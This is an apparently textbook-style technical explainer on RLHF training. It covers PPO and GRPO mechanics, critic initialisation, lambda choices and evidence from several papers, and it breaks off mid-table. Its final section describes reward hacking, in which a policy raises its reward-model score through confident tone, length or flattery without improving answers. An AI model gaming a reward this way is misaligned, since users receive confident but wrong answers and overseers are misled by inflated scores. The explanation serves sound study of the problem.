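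Ouyang and colleagues added another term to InstructGPT's full objective because early policies got worse at public tests such as SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage. The term, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(x)]$, is averaged over texts $x$ from GPT-3's original training data and rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. They set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight of these texts for every answer the policy wrote. This greatly reduced the drop in performance on public tests and hardly changed labellers' preferences.

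### Where zero lies, and answers that never end

Adding 10 to every score leaves the best policy unchanged, because $Z(x)$ grows by the same factor as the numerator. Developers still shift the scores so that reference answers average zero. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues published an open reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation project, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). They scored all the human-written summaries in the SFT data and used the average score to set the constant in the reward model's head. A summary that scores above zero is then better, by the reward model's estimate, than the average human one.

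The shift also helps at the start of training. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu et al., 2023) describes a version that centres the scores on the SFT model's answers, which makes PPO more stable. If all the scores were near 10 and the critic did not yet predict this, nearly every answer would seem better than expected, and the first updates would make both good and bad answers more likely.

The position of zero matters most for answers that reach the length limit without an end marker. Training shaped the reward model's output only at that marker, the last token of a complete answer. In one summary that Huang and colleagues show, the output is −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end marker. Answers without the marker therefore have no valid score, so Huang and colleagues gave them a fixed reward of −1. They suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did the same.

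A reward of −1 discourages endless answers only if ordinary answers get a higher reward. If scores were centred on −10, an endless answer would get a higher reward than almost every finished one, and the policy would learn not to stop. Centring the scores on zero prevents this on average but not for every prompt. For a Reddit post about a man with feelings for a friend, Huang and colleagues report a score of −3.42 for a properly finished summary from their small SFT model. A policy whose summaries were that poor would have got a higher reward by never finishing.

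Some endless answers come from an error in supervised fine-tuning. Training programs pad short examples to a common length with a special token, which they exclude from the loss. If that token is also the end marker, the programs exclude the real end markers too, and the model never learns to write one.

### A four-token answer

PPO needs a reward for every token, but the reward model gives only one score per answer. The program subtracts each token's share of the penalty from its reward and adds the score at the last token. Suppose an answer has four tokens, including the end marker, the reward model scores it 4.5, and the penalty at each token is 0.05. The first three tokens each get a reward of −0.05, and the end marker gets 4.45.

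| Token | Score | Penalty | Token reward | Rewards still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.05 | −0.05 | 4.30 |
| 2 | – | 0.05 | −0.05 | 4.35 |
| 3 | – | 0.05 | −0.05 | 4.40 |
| 4 (end) | 4.5 | 0.05 | 4.45 | 4.45 |

The last column shows the sum of each token's reward and the rewards of all later tokens. The first token's sum is 4.30, which is the score minus all four penalties.

The penalty at each token is the coefficient $\beta$ times the logarithm of the probability ratio, so the two are different quantities even if both are 0.05. In that case the logarithm is 1, which means the policy was about 2.7 times as likely as the starting model to write that token and $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely to write the whole answer. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the same penalty would mean a ratio of about 12 at each token. Real penalties vary from token to token.

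Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but neither InstructGPT nor Huang and colleagues did. A discount of 1% per token would hardly matter in this example, but in an answer of 500 tokens it would shrink a final score of 4.5 to 0.03 at the first token. The policy would then learn almost nothing about how to begin an answer.

The critic learns to predict the numbers in the last column. Subtracting its prediction from the actual number gives the simplest estimate of a token's advantage. If the critic predicted 4.00 before the first token, that token's estimated advantage is 0.30, and the update makes the token more likely. If it predicted 5.00, the estimate is −0.70 and the update makes the token less likely, even though the answer scored well.

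### How PPO limits each update

Generating answers is slow, so PPO uses each batch for several updates. After the first one, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

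where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function keeps $\rho$ within the given limits. With the common $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token that had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage gets no further push once it passes 12%. With a negative advantage, the push stops below 8%. If updates for other tokens have moved it the wrong way, say to 7% when the advantage is positive, the clipping does not apply and PPO still pushes it back up.

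Clipping limits how far the policy can move from its version at the start of the current batch, but over hundreds of batches the policy can still move a long way from the original starting model. The KL penalty limits this total drift because it is measured against the starting model throughout training.

Both depend on exact probabilities. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it would change the probabilities from one calculation to the next. With dropout on, the ratio would differ from 1 even before the policy had changed.

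### InstructGPT's settings and what came later

Ouyang and colleagues trained their policies for 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one answer. They had about 31,000 prompts, so the policy answered each about eight times. They divided the answers into 500 batches of 512 and split each batch into eight parts, with one update per part, for a total of 4,000 updates. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The policies started from SFT models trained for only two epochs, with 10% of GPT-3's original training data mixed in because this helped PPO.

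The table compares these settings with those used by Huang and colleagues and those in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which presented DeepSeek's mathematics model and introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

| Setting | InstructGPT, 2022 | Huang and colleagues, 2024 | DeepSeekMath, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO | GRPO |
| KL coefficient | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Prompts | about 31,000 | about 117,000 | about 144,000 |
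| Answers per prompt at a time | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| Batch size | 512 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Updates per batch | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The three coefficients aren't comparable, even though they look similar. The first two depend on how widely each reward model's scores are spread, and GRPO rescales the scores before using them.

No standard set of numbers has replaced InstructGPT's. Recipes still vary widely, according to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook. GLM-5, for example, goes through three stages of reinforcement learning, then a final stage that merges several skills into one model. One to four updates per batch is common. KL penalties have become rarer with the move to verifiable rewards, and many reasoning-model projects set the coefficient to zero.

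Dropping the penalty makes more sense with verifiable rewards than with a learned reward model, because verifiable rewards stay about as reliable however far the policy moves from its starting model. A team that copies a recent recipe for training reasoning models but uses preference scores as the reward may still need the penalty that the recipe leaves out.

Newer algorithms also change the clipping. In very large models that use only some of their weights for each token, the ratio for a single token can be numerically unstable. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) therefore computes one ratio for the whole answer, adjusted for its length. CISPO limits the weight of each token's update but never sets it to zero, so rare tokens that matter for the reasoning still affect the policy.

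### Comparing answers to the same prompt

GRPO needs no critic. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the rest of PPO stays the same, including the probability ratio and the clipping.

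*DeepSeekMath* argues that GRPO's scoring of each answer relative to its group suits reward models because they learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Shifting the scores so that all reference answers average zero removes only the overall constant, so PPO's critic has to learn the differences between prompts' constants. GRPO removes each prompt's constant exactly by subtracting the mean score of the answers sampled for that prompt.

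Suppose four answers score 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so GRPO gives them advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Four other answers that score 3.03, 3.01, 2.99 and 2.97 get the same advantages. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge would prefer the best answer to the worst 95% of the time in the first group but only 51.5% of the time in the second. GRPO still updates the policy equally strongly for both groups. When the reward model can barely separate the answers, the policy therefore learns mostly from the reward model's errors.

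A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the top answers have advantages of 1.5 and 0.03, which reflect the reward model's confidence. But Lambert points out that the division gives extra weight to a correct answer when it is the only one in its group, and the policy can learn the most from such hard questions. This is a good reason to keep the division for right-or-wrong rewards, but a weaker one for preference scores, where a small spread may only mean that the answers are about equally good.

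If all the scores in a group are equal, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and programs set the advantage to zero. *RePO* (2025), a paper on reusing earlier answers in training, explains that this happens when a task is too easy or too hard, or when the policy's answers have become too alike. Exact ties are common with right-or-wrong rewards but rare with a reward model. Its scores nearly always differ slightly, so near-ties are the greater danger.

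GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, where it doesn't affect the advantages. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1.$$

This estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the policy is 2.7 times as likely as the starting model to write the token, the estimate is 0.37. If the policy is 2.7 times less likely to write it, the estimate is 0.72. The simple logarithm used in PPO would be 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Both estimates have the same average over the policy's own answers, but the newer one is never negative, so it never gives a token a bonus.

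### Selecting answers

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the scores need no preparation. It also works when a team cannot change the language model's weights. But it has to generate extra answers for every request. Best-of-16 generates 15, so after about 17,000 requests it has generated as many extra answers as InstructGPT's policy generated in its whole training run.

In rejection sampling, the policy writes several answers to each training prompt once, a reward model or an automatic check selects the good ones, and the policy then trains on them as in supervised fine-tuning. If the developers keep the best answer to each prompt, only the order of the scores within each prompt matters. If they keep the highest-scoring answers across all prompts, the arbitrary constants in the scores affect the choice and may exclude some prompts for no good reason.

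The method discards a lot of information because it weights every selected answer equally, whether its score was slightly or much higher than the others, and ignores the rejected ones. The selected answers also go out of date as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* compared training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers sampled once from the SFT model with training it on correct answers sampled continually from the current policy. The results were similar early in training, but later the model trained on continually sampled answers did clearly better on two mathematics tests.

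Developers can combine rejection sampling with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1's developers used rejection sampling to help build the dataset of about 800,000 examples for the model's second round of supervised fine-tuning.

### Memory and the choice of method

| Method | Networks in memory | What it needs from the score | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy and critic in training, frozen starting model and reward model | differences, on a scale that fits $\beta$ | sampling many answers per prompt costs too much, or the critic is small |
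| GRPO | policy in training, frozen reward model, and the starting model if there is a KL penalty | relative gaps between answers to one prompt | memory is short and answers are cheap to generate |
| Rejection sampling | policy and reward model while sampling, then only the policy | order within each prompt | the team can run supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning |
| Best-of-N | language model and reward model, neither in training | order | tests of a reward model, few requests, or fixed weights |

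Networks in training take much more memory than frozen ones because the program also stores gradients and running averages for every weight. Santacroce and colleagues report that PPO uses more than three times as much memory as supervised fine-tuning. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama, they estimated about 220 GB, even with one answer at a time. Training only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, reduced this to 68 GB, which fits on one 80 GB processor. Switching the added weights off turns the policy back into the starting model and the critic back into the reward model, so the program needs no separate frozen copies. This saved about another 20%.

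GRPO removes the critic, so how much it reduces the number of weights in training depends on the critic's size. *DeepSeekMath* assumes a critic about as large as the policy, so removing it halves the number. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its critic only 6 billion, so removing the critic would have cut the weights in training by about 3%. In exchange, the policy would have had to generate several answers to each prompt at every step.

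## Reusing the reward model as the critic

PPO uses a critic to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will still earn, and developers often start the critic from a copy of the reward model. The copy has already learned much of what a critic needs, but its initial predictions are badly wrong at most points in the answer. Developers can largely correct this by training the critic briefly before updating the policy. "Critic" can also mean a language model that writes criticisms of answers.

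### Two networks with different jobs

The reward model scores finished answers, and its weights stay fixed while the policy trains. The critic predicts the expected final score of an unfinished answer. That score depends on how the policy tends to finish its answers, which changes during training, so the critic has to keep training too. Suppose the policy has written half of a letter. If it usually finishes such letters well, the critic should predict a score of perhaps 3. If it usually ends them with an invented fact, the critic should predict perhaps 1. The reward model would give any particular finished letter the same score in both cases.

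### Why developers copy the reward model

A critic needs the same structure as a reward model. The reward model has also learned from comparisons what makes an answer good, and it already gives the correct score at the last token.

Planning to reuse the weights can affect the choice of reward model. Ouyang and colleagues kept InstructGPT's reward model small partly because larger ones could be unstable in training, which made them less suitable as critics. The reward model and the policy must also split text into the same tokens, because the critic makes a prediction at each token the policy writes. A reward model from another model family can still score finished answers, but it can't easily become the critic.

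The copied reward model's output is reliable only at the end marker. In the summary from Huang and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, the reward model's first six outputs lie between −4.4 and −7.1, and the output is still −4.63 four tokens before the marker. In all the summaries they examined, the outputs before the end were almost always negative, whichever policy and reward model they used. A critic that copies the reward model, including its head, starts out predicting these same values.

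### Estimating the advantage

For example, the four-token answer from the previous section had token rewards of −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and 4.45, so the critic should have predicted their sum, 4.30, before the first token. An untrained copy might predict −1 instead, which gives an advantage of 4.30 − (−1) = 5.30. The answer would then seem far better than expected, even if it was typical for the policy.

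PPO usually calculates advantages with a more general formula, called generalised advantage estimation (GAE). It starts with the error in the critic's prediction at each token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for token $t$, $V_t$ is the critic's prediction just before that token, and $V_{t+1}$ is the prediction just after it. After the end marker no reward remains, so the prediction there is zero. If the critic expected 4.10 before a token and expects 4.30 after it, the token seems to have improved the answer. The advantage adds up the errors from token $t$ onwards, with less weight on later ones:

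$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. The full formula also has a discount factor, which is normally 1 in language model training.

At $\lambda=1$, the predictions after the first cancel out, leaving the actual sum of rewards minus $V_t$. This estimate is noisy because the sum depends on every random choice the policy makes later in the answer, but the critic's mistakes don't change the direction of the update on average. At $\lambda=0$, the estimate uses only the change from one prediction to the next. It is much less noisy, but any mistake in the two predictions directly affects the advantage.

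Values in between mix the two. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) derives GAE as a weighted average of estimates that use actual rewards for different numbers of tokens. The estimate that adds up the actual rewards for $k$ tokens and uses the critic's prediction for the rest has a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. With the common $\lambda$ of 0.95, about half the weight goes to estimates that use actual rewards for at most 14 tokens.

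The table compares an untrained copy with a trained critic on the same answer, using a $\lambda$ of 0.95.

| Token | Rewards still to come | Untrained copy predicts | Advantage | Trained critic predicts | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.30 | −1.00 | 4.76 | 4.10 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 4.35 | −0.50 | 4.54 | 4.30 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 4.40 | 0.50 | 3.78 | 4.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 (end) | 4.45 | 2.00 | 2.45 | 4.50 | −0.05 |

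The first token's advantage is 25 times as large with the untrained copy as with the trained critic. A poor answer with the same penalties and a score of only 1 would have a return of 0.80 from the first token onward. At $\lambda=1$, the untrained copy would give that token an advantage of 1.80, so the update would make even this poor answer more likely.

Many programs subtract the average advantage of the batch before updating the policy. This removes the part of the error that all tokens share, but the first token's advantage is still 2.31 higher than the last one's. Almost all of this difference comes from the critic's errors, since the rewards still to come differ by only 0.15 between the two tokens.

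### How lambda weakens a distant reward

A preference reward model gives its score at the end of the answer, so the score's direct weight in an earlier token's advantage is $\lambda^n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens from that token to the end. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight is about 0.6% for a token 100 tokens from the end. Huang and colleagues used 0.95 for summaries of at most 53 tokens, so even in the longest ones the first token's weight was about 7%. In a 300-token chat answer, it would be about 0.00002%.

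The rest of the information about the score reaches the early tokens only through the critic's predictions. If these are accurate, no information is lost and the advantages are less noisy, but if they come from an untrained copy, the early tokens' advantages are almost entirely its errors.

The same $\lambda$ often also affects the critic's training target. This target is usually the critic's old prediction plus the advantage, and training reduces the squared difference between target and prediction. In the table, the untrained copy's target at the first token is $-1+4.76=3.76$, fairly close to the correct 4.30. In an answer of a thousand tokens, the first token's target would depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions at other tokens. The critic would then have to learn to predict the end of the answer first, and that information would reach the first token only after many updates.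 With $\lambda=1$, every token's target is the actual sum of rewards, even in the first update.

### Evidence from training on preferences

*InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open Chinese and English language model, compares a critic initialised from the reward model with one initialised from the SFT model. The critic initialised from the reward model had a larger loss during the first few iterations of PPO. After about 20 iterations, its loss was consistently lower than the other critic's, and the policy trained with it received higher rewards.

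Cai and colleagues suggest that the early loss arises because judging a finished answer differs from predicting the outcome of an unfinished one. The later advantage might arise because the reward model represents better what makes an answer good. But the higher rewards are scores from the reward model, so they don't establish that people would have preferred the answers.

Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese policy with a critic initialised from the reward model, and again with one initialised from the SFT model plus a new head with random weights. Both converged to similar results, and the choice affected only the stability of the first updates. In a third version, they trained the critic until its loss was close to zero before starting PPO. This made training steadier, and they recommend it in place of the usual practice of starting with a very low learning rate and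 raising it gradually.

The amount of preference data may explain the disagreement. InternLM2's reward model learned from up to 2.4 million comparisons, while Zheng and colleagues' Chinese reward model learned from about 30,000. A reward model trained on so few comparisons has had less chance to learn anything useful that the SFT model lacks. The two projects also used different base models and prompts, so this is only one possible reason. Both trained the critic before the policy in their final procedure, and this agreement matters more in practice.

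Huang and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that a critic copied from the reward model improves the first policy updates and limits drift from the starting model. This claim is consistent with their own token values, because a copy can be a better starting point than random weights and still be far from a usable critic.

### Evidence from long reasoning

The harm from an untrained copy is clearest in models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe experiments at ByteDance with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They fine-tuned the model on a few dozen examples of the reasoning format, then trained it with PPO, using a critic copied from a reward model and a $\lambda$ of 0.95. The model's answers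 quickly became much shorter, and its accuracy fell.

An automatic check gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, so it did not favour short responses. Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages by position and found that they were much higher for tokens near the beginning, as in the table above. They conclude that this bias led the policy to favour early tokens and stop reasoning sooner. When they trained the critic in advance, response length no longer collapsed.

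The first remedy is value pretraining, in which the policy stays fixed and writes answers while the critic learns to predict the actual sum of rewards. The critic's loss drops quickly as its predictions move into the right range, then more slowly as it learns which tokens make success more likely. The slower stage seems to matter. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on AIME was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining and 30.1% with 100. With 150 steps it was 25.1%, perhaps because the critic had begun to overfit.

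The second remedy is to use different values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. The critic learns with $\lambda=1$, so the final reward reaches every token at full strength. The policy's advantages use a lower value, because noise harms policy updates more than it harms the critic's regression. With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy of 34.3% with a policy $\lambda$ of 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1.

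*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from ByteDance, combined both remedies with five other changes to PPO and then removed the changes one at a time. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved in the two studies. The columns aren't comparable, because the starting models and settings differed.

| Version | Yuan and colleagues | *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with an untrained copy as critic | 5.6 | 5 |
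| Full method without value pretraining | – | 11 |
| Full method without separate lambdas | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Best method without a critic | 35.8 | 50 |

Three runs of the full VAPO method all peaked at 60 or 61, so the losses of 27 and 49 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Removing value pretraining lowered the score more than removing any other change.

The two results for separate lambdas appear to measure different effects. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the version without separate lambdas has the same AIME accuracy as the version with $\lambda=1$ for the policy, so it was probably the same setting, and the gain of 12.5 points came from less noise in the policy's updates. In *VAPO*, removing the separation made the reward fade on its way back to the early tokens, so the loss of 27 points shows the harm a low $\lambda$ does to the critic.

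Yuan and colleagues also claim that separate lambdas add no bias to the policy's updates, whatever critic is used. Their proof shows only that the prediction subtracted in the advantage formula adds no bias. At any $\lambda$ below 1, the advantage also contains the critic's predictions for later tokens, and errors in these change the average direction of the update. The claim therefore holds only if the critic is accurate, which is another reason to pretrain it.

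The follow-up also adjusted the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of each answer:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

This gives $\lambda = 0.95$ for an answer of 400 tokens and 0.9975 for one of 8,000. Removing the adjustment lowered the score by 15 points. The weights in the GAE formula add up to $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is now 5% of the answer's length, so the estimate uses information from further ahead in longer answers. But at the first token, the final reward still has a direct weight of only about 1.3 billionths in the shorter answer and 2 billionths in the longer one, so the policy learns how to begin almost entirely from the critic.

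These experiments may exaggerate the danger for preference training. Yuan and colleagues copied the critic from a reward model but took the reward from an automatic check, so the copy's scores did not necessarily match the scale of the rewards. In ordinary RLHF, the copy at least gives the right value at the end marker. The bias against early tokens is the same in both cases, though, as Huang and colleagues' summaries show. $\lambda$ also seems to matter for preference training. For InternLM2, Cai and colleagues found that a larger value gave higher rewards and chose 0.99, which leaves 5% of the final score's weight 300 tokens earlier.

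### Preparing a critic

A team that wants to start its critic from the reward model can combine the steps that worked in these projects.

1. **Copy the weights and decide what to do with the head.** Cai and colleagues left out the reward model's head, so the critic had to learn a new one. Keeping the head preserves the correct value at the end marker but also the negative values before it. A new head with all its weights at zero and its constant set to the average score predicts that average everywhere, which avoids the bias by position. The original reward model stays unchanged and continues to supply the scores.
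2. **Train the critic with the policy frozen.** The policy answers the training prompts, and the critic learns with $\lambda=1$. The policy is still identical to its starting model, so the KL penalty is zero and the target at every token is simply the answer's final score.
3. **Test the critic on new answers.** These should come from the same policy but from prompts that the critic has not trained on, since too much pretraining can cause overfitting.
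4. **Start training the policy and keep training the critic.** The critic usually has a higher learning rate so that it can follow the policy's changes. Yuan and colleagues used twice the policy's rate, and Cai and colleagues used five times.
5. **Choose the lambdas separately.** A value of 1 for the critic and between 0.95 and 0.99 for the policy is a reasonable start. The longer the answers, the closer the policy's value should be to 1.

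InternLM2 and VAPO both trained the critic for 50 steps before optimising the language model, but how much data that covers depends on the batch size. InternLM2's full run used about 200,000 prompts over 400 iterations, or 500 per iteration, while VAPO used 8,192 answers per step. If each kept the same batch size when pretraining the critic, the InternLM2 critic learned from about 25,000 answers and the VAPO critic from about 410,000. A team should therefore stop pretraining when the critic's predictions on new answers stop improving, rather than after a fixed number of steps.

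The usual measure of those predictions is the explained variance. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, define it as

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)},$$

where $R$ is the actual sum of rewards still to come at a token and $V$ is the prediction. If the sums have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, the explained variance is 0.75. A critic that always predicts the same number gets zero. Below zero, the predictions add more noise to the advantages than they remove. The maximum of 1 is out of reach early in an answer, because the policy hasn't yet made the random choices that decide the score. Yuan and colleagues write that pretraining should bring this measure down to a low value, but by this definition a higher value is better.

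Explained variance doesn't detect a constant error. If every prediction is too low by exactly 5, the errors don't vary and explained variance is 1, its maximum, yet every advantage at $\lambda=1$ is too high by 5. The team should therefore also check the average error, separately for the beginning, middle and end of the answers. This would immediately reveal the bias of a reward model copy that hasn't yet been trained as a critic.

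A pretrained critic can serve for several experiments. Yuan and colleagues saved theirs and loaded it for each later run. This works only while the starting policy and the reward stay the same. If a team retrains its reward model on new comparisons, the critic still predicts the old model's scores and needs more training before policy updates begin.

### When to drop the critic

GRPO and similar methods replace the critic with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. In both ByteDance studies, a badly prepared critic was much worse than none. Standard PPO solved about 5% of the AIME problems when its critic was a copy of the reward model that hadn't been pretrained as a critic, while the methods without a critic solved between 36% and 50%. A team that doesn't have time to pretrain a critic, or whose critic never reaches a positive explained variance, would do better to use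 the average score of a group of answers.

Besides memory and the compute needed to generate answers, answer length matters, because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. This may matter little for a short reply, but in a long solution with one wrong step, GRPO rewards or punishes the good steps along with the bad one.

A well-prepared critic did better than a group average in both studies. When longer answers were allowed, Yuan and colleagues' method scored 48.8% on AIME, compared with 38.9% for GRPO with the same settings. VAPO scored ten points higher than the best earlier method without a critic, but this is weaker evidence that critics help, because VAPO also adopted several of that method's improvements and added others. Both comparisons used automatic checks as the reward. The benefit of a critic is less certain when the reward is a preference score, because the tests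 of critics in InternLM2 and by Zheng and colleagues didn't include a version without one.

A critic is most useful when each attempt takes a lot of computing time. T1, a 122-billion-parameter model that Tencent presented in September 2026, carries out tasks on a computer's command line, with more than 300 commands in some attempts. A program checks the result, so there is no reward model. One training step takes about an hour. GRPO would have to wait for several attempts at each task, including the slowest, before it could calculate any advantages. With a critic, Yang and colleagues needed only one attempt per task and could spend the same computing time on more tasks.

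Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 49.4% of the test tasks. In the first attempt, which used GRPO, it solved 51.7% after 10 steps and the same share after 20. With PPO and a critic as large as the policy, it eventually solved 64.0%. The difference can't be attributed to the critic alone, because the PPO run made three passes over 15,000 tasks and lasted far longer than 20 steps.

Two runs by Yang and colleagues also support pretraining the critic. In the earlier run, the critic had no pretraining, and its explained variance started at −33.6 and was below zero for 30 of 58 recorded steps. In the main run, the pretrained critic's explained variance never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The runs also differed in their tasks and rewards, but the gap is so large that pretraining probably explains much of it.

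A more accurate critic doesn't guarantee a better policy. In smaller experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's increased the explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the policy's reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues concluded that the reward contained too little information, because most attempts at the hard tasks failed and received a reward of zero. If a reward model can't tell good answers from bad ones, predicting its scores more accurately won't help the policy.

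### Using a trained critic to generate answers

Developers usually discard the critic after training, but it can help choose between unfinished answers. Best-of-N sampling has to complete every answer before the reward model can score it. A trained critic can compare answers after the first few sentences, which an ordinary reward model can't do reliably because it was trained to score only complete answers.

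Suppose a program starts 16 answers of 500 tokens each. After 50 tokens, it continues only the four with the highest predictions from the critic. It generates 2,600 tokens instead of 8,000, and the reward model then picks the best of the four. The program could also run the critic on several possible next tokens and favour those with higher predictions, but this requires much more computation per token.

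The critic's predictions apply to the policy and reward it was trained on, so they become less reliable if the developer changes either. The critic also learns to predict the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model scores flattering answers too highly, the critic will also score openings that lead to flattery too highly.

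## How the policy exploits the reward model

A reward model learns which features went with human approval in its training data. Some of them, such as a correct calculation, help make an answer good, while others, such as length or a confident tone, only tend to accompany good answers. Optimisation trains the policy to produce more of any feature that raises the score, so the score can rise without the answers getting better. Researchers call this reward hacking, though it requires no intention to deceive.

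Suppose a starting model answers 100 questions. It gives 70 answers in a confident tone, 60 of them right, and 30 in a hesitant tone, 10 of them right. A reward model that had learned only to score confident answers higher would pick a right answer over a wrong one about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. That would be a respectable accuracy on human comparisons.

The policy could raise its score by learning more facts, but sounding confident about everything is much easier. All 100 answers would then get the top score, but still only 70 would be right, and readers could no longer use confidence to help tell which. Testing the reward model on the held-out pairs would not reveal the problem, because those answers came from the starting model, which was still more often right when it sounded confident.

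### Where the errors come from

Some of the reward model's errors come from the human judges. If they miss a false statement because it sounds plausible, the reward model learns to score plausible falsehoods highly. More comparisons from the same judges will only reinforce the error. Correcting it requires judges with more time, knowledge or help.

Other errors occur when the reward model learns a shortcut that the judges did not use. The judges may have chosen detailed answers for their content, while the reward model learned only that they usually chose the longer answer. The same judges would reject a padded answer if they saw it next to a concise one, so training the reward model on new comparisons of this kind can correct the shortcut.

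The reward model also has to score text unlike anything in its training data. Training did not constrain its scores for such text, so they can be very high even when nothing in the dataset justifies it. Unfinished answers are a simple example, and developers replace their scores with a fixed reward.

A team can find out which kind of error its reward model has by showing its usual judges some of the policy's highest-scoring answers next to ordinary ones. If the judges agree with the scores but experts don't, the error comes from the judges. If the judges disagree with the scores, the reward model has learned a shortcut or is scoring unfamiliar text.

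### What reward models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for shortcuts in two datasets of human choices. In PRISM, about 1,400 people in 38 countries rated answers from 21 language models, which gives 57,900 pairs. In the English part of Community Alignment, people in India and the United States chose among four answers from a single Llama model, which gives 137,000 pairs.

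For each dataset, the researchers trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets, so that every pair was in 20 of them and missing from five. They then compared the probability $p$ that the reward models gave to the human choice with and without the pair in training:

$$M = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair in training}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair held out}\,].$$

If $p$ averages 0.95 for reward models trained with the pair and 0.40 for those trained without it, $M$ is 0.55, and the models get this pair right only by memorising it. If $p$ is 0.95 either way, $M$ is zero, and the models can get the pair right using a general pattern learned from other pairs. To see what the memorised pairs had in common, the researchers labelled every answer with 84 features, such as its complexity and politeness, and used these to predict $M$.

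The reward models memorised easy pairs, in which people had rated one answer far above the other. They predicted these pairs well after training on them. On new pairs, they predicted easy ones hardly better than others, except where the gap between the ratings was widest. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, since a good reward model would use general rules for obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones. In PRISM, the loss included the gap between the ratings, which may explain part of the result. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the reward models were not given the gap directly.

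The reward models also memorised incidental details of how the data was collected. In PRISM, the most important feature was which language model had written each answer. The reward models learned to give higher scores to text in the style of popular models, and memorised the cases in which a less popular one won. In Community Alignment, one feature that mattered was whether the user was recruited in a second wave, which was meant to add people with less education.

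On new pairs, the reward models relied too much on length and compliance, favouring longer, more complex answers and answers that did what the user asked. They had to memorise the training pairs in which a short answer or a refusal had won. This is the most important finding for policy optimisation, because everything the policy writes is new to the reward model. Memorising an exception corrects the score of that one text, but new short answers and refusals still score too low.

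The reward models in this study had only 1 billion parameters, and the researchers used LoRA to train added weights equal to about 2% of that number. A reduced version of the study with 3-billion-parameter models gave closely matching results, but the largest reward models are more than 20 times that size. The researchers also trained for three epochs even though validation results were best after one, so a normally trained reward model would probably memorise less. The features explained only 39% of the variation in $M$ in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment. The researchers did not train a policy, so they identified what a policy could exploit but did not measure how much it would do so in practice.

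### Length

Singhal and colleagues trained policies using PPO and their reward models for three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers), StackExchange votes and RLCD (pairs written by a language model). Answers became longer on all three.

To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average score before and after PPO within each band. The average improvement within the bands is the part of the gain that a change in length can't explain.

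| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Gain in score | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
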